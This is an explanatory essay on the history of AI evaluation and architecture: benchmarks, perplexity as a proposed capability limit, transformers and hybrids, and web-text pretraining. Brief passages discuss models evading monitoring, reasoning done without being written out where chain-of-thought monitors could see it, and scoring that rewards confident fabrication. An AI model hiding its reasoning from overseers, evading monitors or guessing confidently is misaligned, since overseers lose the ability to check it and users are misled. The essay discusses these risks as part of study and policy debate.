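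The two entrants in the first contest were a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the engineering firm BBN. A hidden Markov model uses statistics of recorded speech to work out the most probable words behind a stretch of sound. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", and BBN's narrow win was a general surprise. Five more teams were invited the following year, and the statistical approach beat the rules decisively.

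Because the scoring program was public, researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Groups without DARPA money joined to share the data and compare results. Liberman also describes a feedback loop in which statistical methods are good at interpreting ambiguous sounds but need a lot of data, which makes shared data more valuable. Arthur's model of lock-in is driven by increasing returns of this kind. At a major language conference in 2010, all 274 presentations used published data and published evaluation methods.

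### Three eras and a monoculture

Koch and Peterson divide the field's history into an era of symbolic AI, when researchers tried to write down the rules of thought, an era of benchmarking from 1987 to 2011, and an era of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) from 2012 to 2021, where their study stops. They interviewed 45 people, including officials who set up the first contests. They also analysed 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018, searching titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords associated with five approaches. They used a statistical model to estimate how fast papers on each approach were appearing, and when that rate changed by more than chance would explain.

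During the second era, no approach dominated for long. Decision trees and Bayesian networks were popular in the early 1990s because people could trace how they reached a result, and support vector machines took over in the middle of the decade, partly because they came with mathematical guarantees. Benchmark accuracy mattered most, but Pat Langley, the first editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, also asked for theoretical and psychological evaluations. Papers often included a *learning curve*, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows how quickly a method learns.

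From 2013, the rate of papers on neural networks rose sharply, while other approaches stayed at about the same rate and so shrank to a small share of a fast-growing field. Koch and Peterson call the result a *monoculture* and blame benchmarking for much of it. When researchers need a record score to publish somewhere prestigious, the safest plan is to improve the current leader slightly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) builds on this argument, noting that such tests suit deep learning particularly well because its scores rise reliably as the models grow.

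The paper counts are good evidence for when the change happened but weaker evidence for why. They would look much the same if the other approaches had been worse, and Koch and Peterson themselves say those approaches could not make equal use of larger datasets and new chips. Fields can also become uniform without a leaderboard, as psychology did with the 5 percent test. Benchmarks seem more likely to have sped up the convergence than to have caused it, and they probably also removed the credit that slower-growing methods used to get for being easy to understand or needing little data.

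### The contest of 2012

Histories of deep learning usually start with the annual competition held from 2010 to 2017 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Programs learned from about 1.2 million of the photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet missed the right answer on 15.3 percent of the new photographs. The runner-up, which used other methods, missed it on 26.2 percent.

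Few people had expected this. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), most of the machine learning community considered deep networks computationally impractical and theoretically inelegant. AlexNet's design was similar to that of a 1989 network, but AlexNet was far larger and was trained on graphics chips. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of interviews, the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, or might still not have accepted it.

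So the benchmarking that Koch and Peterson blame for narrowing the field also helped an unfashionable method gain acceptance. Both accounts can be right. A leaderboard helps an unpopular method that can already win, because its score is hard to dispute, but does little for one that needs ten years of work first. Neural networks were in that second position around 2000, when they were slow and difficult to train and researchers were leaving them for support vector machines.

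In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho gives the contest format more credit than any particular kind of model. He calls the common task framework, combined with a culture that cares about prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. His examples include the speech and translation programmes that followed Wayne's design and the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition to predict film ratings that ended in 2009, three years before AlexNet. Liberman's experience supports this view. In one field after another, error rates fell by a roughly constant percentage each year, mostly through small improvements. If the error rate fell by 15 percent a year, a system that gets 40 percent of words wrong would get about 8 percent wrong after ten years.

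Contests did not always produce such progress, though. Liberman reports that error rates on one well-known collection of telephone conversations had stalled at between 20 and 30 percent around 2000. Donoho's reading explains why the field noticed a better method so quickly in 2012, but not where that method came from.

### What a score can miss

Critics of benchmarks have three main complaints, some better supported than others. One is that a benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* points out that scientists now use benchmarks to support claims that the tests were not designed for. A high score on ImageNet shows that a program can sort photographs chosen and labelled the way ImageNet's were, but it doesn't show that the program can see.

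Another complaint is that the choice of test determines which method wins. Suppose method A gets 80 percent right after 100 training examples and 85 percent after 10,000, while method B gets 60 and then 95. A leaderboard would rank A first if its training set were small and B first if it were large. *Position* (2026), an argument for judging machine learning research by its ideas, cites work on this "benchmark lottery" and other studies in which the random starting point of training made more difference than the reported improvement. Scores also depend on which questions happen to be in the test. If two systems would each get 80 percent right in the long run, and each takes a different test of 500 questions, their scores will typically differ by a couple of percentage points by chance. Many leaderboards rank systems by smaller gaps than that and give no margin of error.

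People worried most about test data leaking into training, which can happen without any cheating. If thousands of researchers keep the ideas that do well on the same test set, the field gradually fits its models to those examples. By 2019 researchers had been reusing ImageNet's test images for most of a decade, so Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built a new test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure for collecting and labelling photographs as closely as they could. Every model scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and a gain of one point on the old test generally came with a gain of more than one point on the new one.

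If overuse of the test set had led recent models to exploit quirks of the old images, they should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder. The leaderboard percentages were therefore an unreliable guide to how well these systems would do elsewhere, but the ranking, which researchers mainly used, held up well.

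Language models are a harder case because they learn from much of the public web, where test questions often appear with their answers. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues checked for this leakage by writing new problems in the style of a popular test. Several families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models' scores hardly changed. Leakage seems to inflate some developers' scores much more than others'.

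Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, in 2020, the best model got 44 percent, and guessing would get 25. In March 2023 OpenAI reported 86 percent for GPT-4. Scores rose faster on GPQA, a set of science questions for people with doctorates. GPT-4 got 39 percent when the test came out in November 2023, and ten months later OpenAI's o1 got about 77 percent on its hardest part, more than the human experts. Once the best systems are close to full marks, the remaining differences in score are weak evidence of which system is better, especially if some of the answers in the key are wrong. Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 6.5 percent of MMLU's questions contain errors.

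### What a single score rewards

Some of the drawbacks matter more for safety than for measuring progress. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will never score lower than one that admits ignorance. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring helps to explain why models confidently make things up. OpenAI published an example from a test of short factual questions:

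| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts the first model ahead. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer reverses the order by a wide margin and is no harder to automate. The problem here is the scoring rule people chose, not the use of shared tests.

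A natural response is to build benchmarks for safety, and researchers have built many. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined the scores of dozens of models on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single measure of capability, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Several correlated very strongly, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Tests of social bias correlated much less. More capable models had more knowledge that could help someone build weapons, so they did worse on a safety benchmark that tests for it.

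A safety benchmark whose scores rise with capability can still measure something worthwhile, since a model that knows more facts may well repeat fewer myths. But a developer can then raise the score without doing any safety work and report the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues propose reporting each safety benchmark's correlation with capability and putting more effort into problems that general improvement does not solve. Reporting the correlation would take little work. However, a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety, since it could just as well measure something irrelevant.

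### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In late 2026 the leading laboratories began to argue about whether one score could serve as a speed limit for the industry. On 22 November OpenAI published the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed *perplexity* as that score. On 30 November the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

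Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before any later stage. Frederick Jelinek and colleagues at IBM introduced it in 1977 to describe the difficulty of speech recognition tasks. Suppose a model reads four tokens, and just before each one it had given the correct token a probability of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The *surprisal* of a token, as Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains, is −log₂(probability), measured in bits. Here the values are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits. The average is the cross-entropy loss that pretraining minimises, and perplexity is 2 raised to that power:

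loss = (1 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 4 = 2 bits

perplexity = 2² = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Laboratories usually use natural logarithms instead, which makes the loss 1.39 and leaves the perplexity at 4.

OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished computer code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants developers to agree on loss levels that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. He expects the next important range to be 0.68 to 0.70.

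*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) observes that the measure has stayed informative while many benchmarks became obsolete. The measure can also reveal a change of pace early. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fitted lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

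The main objection came on 4 December from Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but argues that a limit based on it would miss everything that reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compares the loss of several models with their scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic maintains. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, collects the figures:

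| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is much less capable, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 instead of the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that developers could change the measured loss by choosing different training data or test formats, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

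How much a limit would miss is partly an empirical question. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examined 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on a similar index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If the same held for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a strict limit would roughly halve the speed of progress. Kaplan's objection would then show that the limit is incomplete, not that it is useless. Progress under a limit could also be faster than this estimate, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

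Perplexities from different laboratories are also hard to compare because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, laboratories divide text into tokens differently. The four tokens in the example carry 8 bits of surprisal in total. A laboratory whose tokens were twice as long would count two tokens at 4 bits each and report a perplexity of 16 for the same prediction. Dividing the total surprisal by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens, as Ivanov did, corrects this.

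Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give every Z in the test a probability of zero, making its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that, but subtler tricks might work. Lowering the probability of the last token in the example from 1/4 to 1/1,024 would raise perplexity from 4 to 16. Larsen and colleagues also worry that laboratories would keep discovering better training methods under the limit and could make a sudden jump if it lapsed. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance.

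OpenAI's proposal names no neutral scorer, and each laboratory would score itself on its own private code. In Wayne's 1985 design, by contrast, a neutral agency scored everyone on the same data. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could build a shared test set fairly easily. Without one, outsiders would have to trust scores reported by companies that benefit from good results.

Making perplexity prominent could also encourage developers to improve it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence suggesting that models with better perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a human or a program to check. That is a reason to avoid competing on perplexity and an argument for a limit, and Kaplan's concern about reinforcement learning has to outweigh these arguments.

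### Could the field have measured itself differently?

Before the common task method, peers judged theories and demonstrations, but by 1985 this no longer worked for a field that needed government money. The more serious alternative was to keep shared tests but report several qualities at once. Researchers did this in the 1990s, using learning curves and theories of how to balance accuracy against simplicity or the amount of computation.

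Langley defended that broader approach as an editor, and Recht, whose replication is one of the best defences of benchmarks, later defended it too. In a prize lecture in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because it had abandoned the theoretical standards of ten years earlier. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that rejecting working methods because no theory explains them yet is like looking for lost keys under a street light.

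Researchers first adopted shared test sets because a sponsor needed results it could verify. The practice then spread because it settled arguments and because shared data became more useful as more people used them. The field's size may have made something like it unavoidable. Some people interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* saw benchmarks as a way to track progress once the field was too large for everyone to know each other.

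Nobody has compared a field that ranks its work by one score with a similar field that uses several. Comparing AI before and after 1987 is a poor substitute, because computers improved enormously over the same period. So the strong form of Koch and Peterson's claim, that benchmarking made the field miss better ideas, remains untested, as does the opposite claim that the field lost nothing of value.

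Shared tests, scored by someone outsiders can trust, seem nearly necessary for any large field that spends other people's money. Reporting only one accuracy figure was a contested choice, and it would be easy to reverse in part, because a leaderboard can add columns for wrong answers, computing cost or margins of error. Giving up old benchmarks is harder because researchers can no longer compare new systems with earlier ones, but they already lose that comparison whenever a test stops being useful. The terms of a perplexity limit are even easier to change than the leaderboard, because no agreement between laboratories depends on them yet.

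## Transformers, graphics chips and the alternatives they displaced

By 2022, transformers topped the main leaderboards for language, images and speech. A transformer is a neural network with a particular *architecture*, or plan for how numbers flow from one layer to the next. A group based mainly at Google designed it for machine translation in 2017. Transformers displaced recurrent networks in language and then convolutional networks in images, though both older designs had competent defenders. Transformers suited the graphics chips that researchers already owned, so some people have asked how much of their success was due to the chips.

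### One token at a time, or all of them at once

A *recurrent* network reads a text in order. It keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and updates it after each token, so the state after the hundredth token depends on the state after the ninety-ninth. Everything the network retains about the earlier text has to fit into the state, which stays the same size however long the text is. The best-known recurrent network before 2017 was the LSTM (long short-term memory).

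A transformer keeps information about every token instead. In the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed, each token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares one token's query with another token's key by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the token's new representation is the weighted average of the values. If Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query, then

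attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For example, three tokens with final scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 67, 24 and 9 percent. When a language model writes text, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Translation researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks, and the new idea was to remove the recurrent part.

No token has to wait for another, so a transformer can process a whole text at once in training. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. For n tokens, each represented by d numbers, the work in one layer is roughly n² × d operations for attention and n × d² for recurrence. But the recurrent layer has to do its work in n consecutive steps. Suppose that d is 512, as in the smaller of the 2017 models, and that a chip can do a million operations in each tick of its clock:

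| Length of text | Attention: operations | Attention: ticks | Recurrence: operations | Recurrence: ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 5 million | 6 | 26 million | 100 |
| 1,000 tokens | 512 million | 512 | 262 million | 1,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 51 billion | 51,200 | 2.6 billion | 10,000 |

Each recurrent step needs only about 262,000 operations and must finish before the next can start, so almost three-quarters of the chip is idle. Attention takes fewer operations than recurrence only up to 512 tokens, but on this chip it is faster up to nearly 2,000. Developers can use the idle part to process other texts, though memory limits how many.

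In 2017, the larger transformer scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test after training for three and a half days on eight graphics chips. The score is in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier score was 26.4, from a group of convolutional networks that had used over three times as much computing. By 2018, most of the leading language systems used transformers. Developers were starting to pretrain large models at about the same time, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the transformer's lead was especially wide in pretraining.

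### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" to describe an idea succeeding because it fits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than other ideas. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he had trouble making precise enough parts. Other people rediscovered its main principles a century later, when they had the electronics to make them work.

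Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had most of the ingredients of deep learning by 1989, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. The specialised AI machines of the 1980s mostly suited LISP and Prolog, the languages of rule-based AI. Graphics chips, developed for games and animation, do many simple multiplications at once, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

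These cases show that the wrong hardware can delay a good idea for decades. It is harder to tell how many good ideas it has stopped permanently, because we can recognise only those that eventually succeeded. Hooker suggests that hardware is now holding back the capsule network, a design for recognising objects from different angles, which runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips. It is unclear whether the design deserved more work or was a dead end.

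Vaswani and colleagues were open about designing for the hardware. They compared queries with keys by multiplying them, rather than using a small extra network, because fast code for multiplying matrices already existed. Multiplication had done worse with long queries, so they divided the result by √d to compensate. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, said in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast that it would be a "real coincidence" if the architecture that runs fastest were also the smartest.

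But running fast on affordable machines is a merit, so it would be misleading to call a design lucky for succeeding that way. If one design can learn from ten times as much text for the same money, it may produce the better model even if it learns less from each page.

The more worrying part of Hooker's thesis is that chipmakers then start designing for the winner. A new chip takes two to three years and typically $30 million to $80 million to develop, so its makers prefer to optimise for models that already have customers. Rush describes the result as a loop, much like the one in Arthur's model: transformers work, so engineers build hardware for them, which makes them work better still. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, thus creating a market for those chips.

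### Values and skills that come with the winner

Dotan and Milli (2020) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that the 2012 ImageNet contest promoted deep learning and also changed the criteria by which researchers judge models. Researchers began to test methods mainly with large datasets and a lot of computing power, the conditions in which deep learning does best. The computing power used for notable AI results doubled about every two years until 2012, and every 3.4 months afterwards. Dotan and Milli think the new criteria carry social values, because they favour organisations that can afford the computing and give little weight to privacy or the environment.

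They make a persuasive case that the field could have used other criteria. But a different architecture wouldn't necessarily have served those values better, since any network that kept improving with more data and computing power would have encouraged the same spending.

Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, describe transformers as a second wave of unification, after deep learning itself. One benefit is that image specialists can now easily read papers about language. Physicists seek unified theories because they believe all matter consists of the same few particles, but machine learning researchers have no comparable reason to expect one architecture to suit everything. Fishman and Hancox-Li list path dependence and a loss of methodological diversity among the risks, and suggest that transformers' lead over convolutional networks in vision may itself result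 from path dependence.

Unification also makes transformers harder to replace, because a rival architecture has to replace skills, code and chips that several fields share. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Phillip Isola told students that transformers would get them jobs, and also that there would be a new architecture the following year. Students who learn transformers to get jobs make it less likely that a new architecture will take over.

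### Recurrent networks on equal terms

Merity (2019), in *Single Headed Attention RNN*, imagined a history in which nobody had published the transformer, and tried to show that the field could have gone in another direction. Working alone, Merity updated an older LSTM, added a little attention, and trained it in about a day on one graphics chip. The task was to predict text from Wikipedia. The score is the average surprisal in bits per character, so lower is better:

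| Model | Attention heads | Weights | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merity's LSTM, no attention | 0 | 51 million | 1.330 |
| Mogrifier LSTM | 0 | 48 million | 1.146 |
| Merity's LSTM, one head | 1 | 52 million | 1.076 |
| Merity's LSTM, one head per layer | 4 | 54 million | 1.068 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 160 | 41 million | 1.06 |
| Adaptive Transformer | 96 | 39 million | 1.02 |
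| Sparse Transformer | 240 | 95 million | 0.99 |

Merity's model came close to the transformers without much tuning, and a single attention head (one copy of the attention operation) gave it nearly all the benefit of four. This is good evidence that a language model does not need attention everywhere. It also suggests that some attention helps a great deal, though less than the first row implies. Merity did not tune the version in that row separately, and the Mogrifier did far better with no attention.

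Results at this size can be misleading, however. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million weights, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the amounts of computing in use in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. Because the experiments used a plain, single-layer LSTM, they measure how much better the transformer was than what it replaced, but don't show how good recurrent networks could have become if researchers had worked on them as much.

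### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across a whole image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced a transformer that treats small squares of an image as tokens. The paper reported that this transformer matched ResNets, a popular family of convolutional networks, with a half to a quarter of the computing. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks could not make good use of very large datasets. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) challenged this with an updated convolutional design that matched or beat transformers of similar size.

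Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, made a larger comparison. They pretrained a convolutional network called NFNet on about four billion labelled images, then tested it on ImageNet against published results for transformers pretrained on a similar collection. The computing is in core hours on two generations of Google's own AI chips:

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Newer chip (TPU-v4) | Older chip (TPU-v3) |
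|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 90.3–90.4% | 110,000 | 250,000 |
| ViT-g/14 (transformer) | 90.2% | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 (transformer) | 90.3% | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 (transformer) | 90.45% | 280,000 | over 500,000 |

Several of these times are estimates, but the accuracies are nearly identical. On the newer chip, the convolutional network is the fastest of the four. On the older one, two of the transformers are faster, because the NFNet code was optimised for the newer chip. So one generation of hardware was enough to change the ranking, as one would expect from Hooker's thesis, though the differences were small.

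### State-space models and hybrids

By 2023 researchers had proposed many cheaper versions of attention, and none had replaced the ordinary transformer outside a few niches. The more serious challengers in language are a newer kind of recurrent network, including *state-space models* such as Mamba. Their designers removed the old bottleneck by making the update linear. If each step multiplies the state by a and adds the new input x, then after three tokens

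state = a²x₁ + ax₂ + x₃

A chip can calculate the three terms at the same time and add them up. In practice a varies from token to token, but a similar method works. This shortcut is not available for an LSTM, because its update is not linear. Recurrent networks therefore became competitive again partly because researchers adapted them to the hardware that had favoured transformers.

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, 2024) compared a transformer with a state-space model called Mamba-2, each with about eight billion weights and trained on the same data. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 29 percent on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, which is not much better than guessing, while the transformer scored 46. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 48.7 and the transformer 50.1, and Mamba-2 was ahead on the average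 of the standard tasks. But even after the longer training, Mamba-2 was still bad at looking up a number in a long phone book, because its state has a fixed size and cannot hold every entry, while a transformer can use attention to look back at the right line.

The obvious remedy is a hybrid with both kinds of layer. Waleffe and colleagues built one with 24 Mamba-2 layers and only four attention layers. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, and they predicted that it could generate text up to eight times as fast.

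*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test so far. The Allen Institute for AI had trained Olmo 3, an open transformer with seven billion weights. In three-quarters of its layers, attention covered only the most recent 4,096 tokens. Merrill and colleagues replaced those layers with recurrent ones, kept nearly everything else the same, and trained the new model on up to six trillion tokens. It reached Olmo 3's score on the MMLU exam with 49 percent fewer tokens. After midtraining, it scored 43.1 percent on a harder version of the exam, against 36.6 for Olmo 3, but the two were level on one of the coding tests. On long texts, it scored 76.9 against 70.9 when both models used the same method to extend their context. It also saves memory, since a recurrent layer needs about one megabyte for a text of 32,000 tokens, while a full attention layer needs about 512.

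The settings came from a recipe for transformers, so any bias in this comparison probably favours the transformer. Smaller matched experiments suggest that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at one billion weights and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. The second figure is extrapolated from models no larger than about a billion weights, so it is much less certain.

Text models that use *diffusion* start with a blank or scrambled passage and improve all of it over several rounds, rather than writing one token after another. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that they might be better than transformers in the long run but lack efficient hardware. That is a conjecture, and it treats diffusion models and transformers as rivals, although a diffusion model can still use attention and consist mostly of transformer layers.

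### Hybrids in use and a bet about 2027

Several companies have moved beyond experimenting with hybrids. Merrill and colleagues list NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear among those of 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 in 2026. Some hybrids have been trained on as many as 36 trillion tokens, but Merrill and colleagues write that there is no consensus on whether the advantages justify the cost and risk of switching. The companies with the strongest closed models publish little about their architectures, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether those models are hybrids.

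Rush has a public bet on the question with Jonathan Frankle, another machine learning researcher. According to the terms quoted in *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market, Frankle wins if "a Transformer-like model" still holds "the state-of-the-art position" on "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027. Rush took the other side out of optimism about a state-space model called S4, but by October 2022 expected to lose. Rush explained that training a very large model requires years of planning, so developers avoid major changes even if a better architecture exists.

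The bet was still open in early December 2026. Traders on Manifold have put Frankle's chances at 64 percent, while 19 forecasters on Metaculus (2024) gave 98 percent on a similar question. Part of the uncertainty may be about what "Transformer-like" means. A Manifold user reports that Rush would count a model made of several transformer experts, but the terms don't mention hybrids. Since the hybrids keep some attention and most of the transformer's overall structure, Frankle seems likely to win on either reading. By Rush's argument, a win for Frankle would be weak evidence that the transformer is the best design.

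### Would another architecture have led to the same place?

Smith and colleagues conclude more broadly from their results on images that the computing and data available for training matter most, provided the model is sensibly designed. If they are right, a field without transformers would still have built similar systems.

The evidence from language supports a weaker version of this. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used for notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. At that rate, the transformer's 77-fold advantage in 2017 equals about three years of growth. They extrapolate an advantage of about 350 times at 2023 levels, which equals a little over four years. These figures probably overstate how much progress would have been delayed without transformers, because researchers would have put more work into recurrent networks and might have found the linear kind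 sooner. At the same rate, the 1.9-fold saving from a large hybrid equals between five and six months of growth.

So the choice between an old LSTM and a transformer mattered a great deal, while the choice among good modern designs seems to matter much less. Smith and colleagues' claim depends heavily on the words "sensibly designed", since nobody knew in 2016 that the LSTM would fall so far behind.

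### Tools built for transformers

Architectures with similar scores can differ in how easy they are to inspect. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models more interpretable, because researchers can see how much weight each token places on the others, and some heads seemed to follow the grammar of a sentence. The weights show where information could have come from, but not what the network did with it. In a model like Olmo Hybrid, three in four layers have no such weights. Those layers keep earlier text only as a mixture in the state, so researchers have to trace a word's influence another way, such as by changing the word and rerunning the model.

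Other tools depend less on the architecture. One example is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal numbers to detect a particular property of the text. Hybrids also have a list of numbers for each token in every layer, so probes should be possible in them too, but developers would have to retrain the probes and check that they still work. Programs that monitor a model's actions or written output could stay as they are, unless the new layers let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

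A shared architecture helps safety research because a method that works on a small public transformer is more likely to work on a large private model if that model is also a transformer. Developers who switch to hybrids to save computation should weigh that saving against the work of rebuilding and retesting their oversight tools.

### Attention in some layers or in all of them

The transformer had workable rivals in 2017. Convolutional networks held the best translation score on the English-to-German test, and LSTMs were the usual choice for language. Merity and the developers of state-space models were among the competent people who went on defending the alternatives, as were Smith and colleagues in vision.

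The transformer became the standard for language because it translated better with less computing. That was a fair reason, although the result depended on chips suited to large matrix multiplications. Its spread to images owed more to comparisons with outdated convolutional networks. Researchers have since tested transformers and their rivals on nearly equal terms, but the language comparisons covered here only include models with up to about eight billion weights, and the alternatives have not had the years of refinement that transformers have had.

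Switching to a hybrid is fairly cheap, because developers can replace some layers and keep most of their data, code and chips. Merrill and colleagues even reused Olmo 3's post-training recipe. A design that did not rely on matrix multiplication would also need new hardware and software, so even if it were better, people might not find out.

Learning from trillions of tokens nearly required an architecture that can train in parallel. Some form of attention also looks hard to avoid, since pure state-space models are poor at exact recall and the successful hybrids all keep some attention. Using attention in every layer was a contested choice, and some developers are already reversing it.

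## Pretraining on text scraped from the web

Nearly all of today's language models are trained mostly on text from the web, or on text generated by other models that were trained on it. OpenAI moved to web text in two steps, with GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and most developers now use it too. Both times, OpenAI chose which pages to include using little-tested rules of thumb.

### Pages that Reddit users liked

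Before 2019, researchers usually trained a language model on one kind of text, such as news articles, Wikipedia or novels. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They wanted its training text to be as varied as possible, because ordinary web pages contain accidental demonstrations of many tasks. In one of their examples, a man complains about the word "perfume" and adds that it is better in French, "parfum". A network that learns to predict sentences like this one also learns some translation.

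They considered two other routes. One was to train a network on many labelled datasets at once. The most ambitious attempts had combined 10 and 17 datasets, each paired with a goal, and Radford and colleagues doubted that people could make new pairs fast enough. The other was to learn from dialogue. Jason Weston had argued for this in 2016, with a small system that learned to answer questions by predicting a teacher's replies. Radford and colleagues found this attractive but too restrictive, because the internet holds a vast amount of information that a machine can learn from without anyone talking to it.

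Common Crawl was the obvious source of web text, but earlier users had complained that many of its documents were "mostly unintelligible". One team had kept only documents that resembled the test it was targeting. Radford and colleagues did not want to assume what their model would be used for, so they relied on users of Reddit, a discussion site where people post links and vote on them, to select pages. They collected every page linked from a Reddit post with a score of at least three. This gave them 45 million links and, after they removed duplicates and all of Wikipedia, slightly over 8 million documents, which they called WebText. According to *WebText Background*, written for the public re-creation OpenWebText2, they also removed pages that were not in English.

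GPT-2 beat the best earlier results on seven of eight text-prediction datasets without further training. This is weak evidence for the value of web text, because GPT-2 was also more than ten times the size of OpenAI's previous model, and Radford and colleagues did not train the same network on an equal amount of text from books and newspapers.

### GPT-3's quality filter

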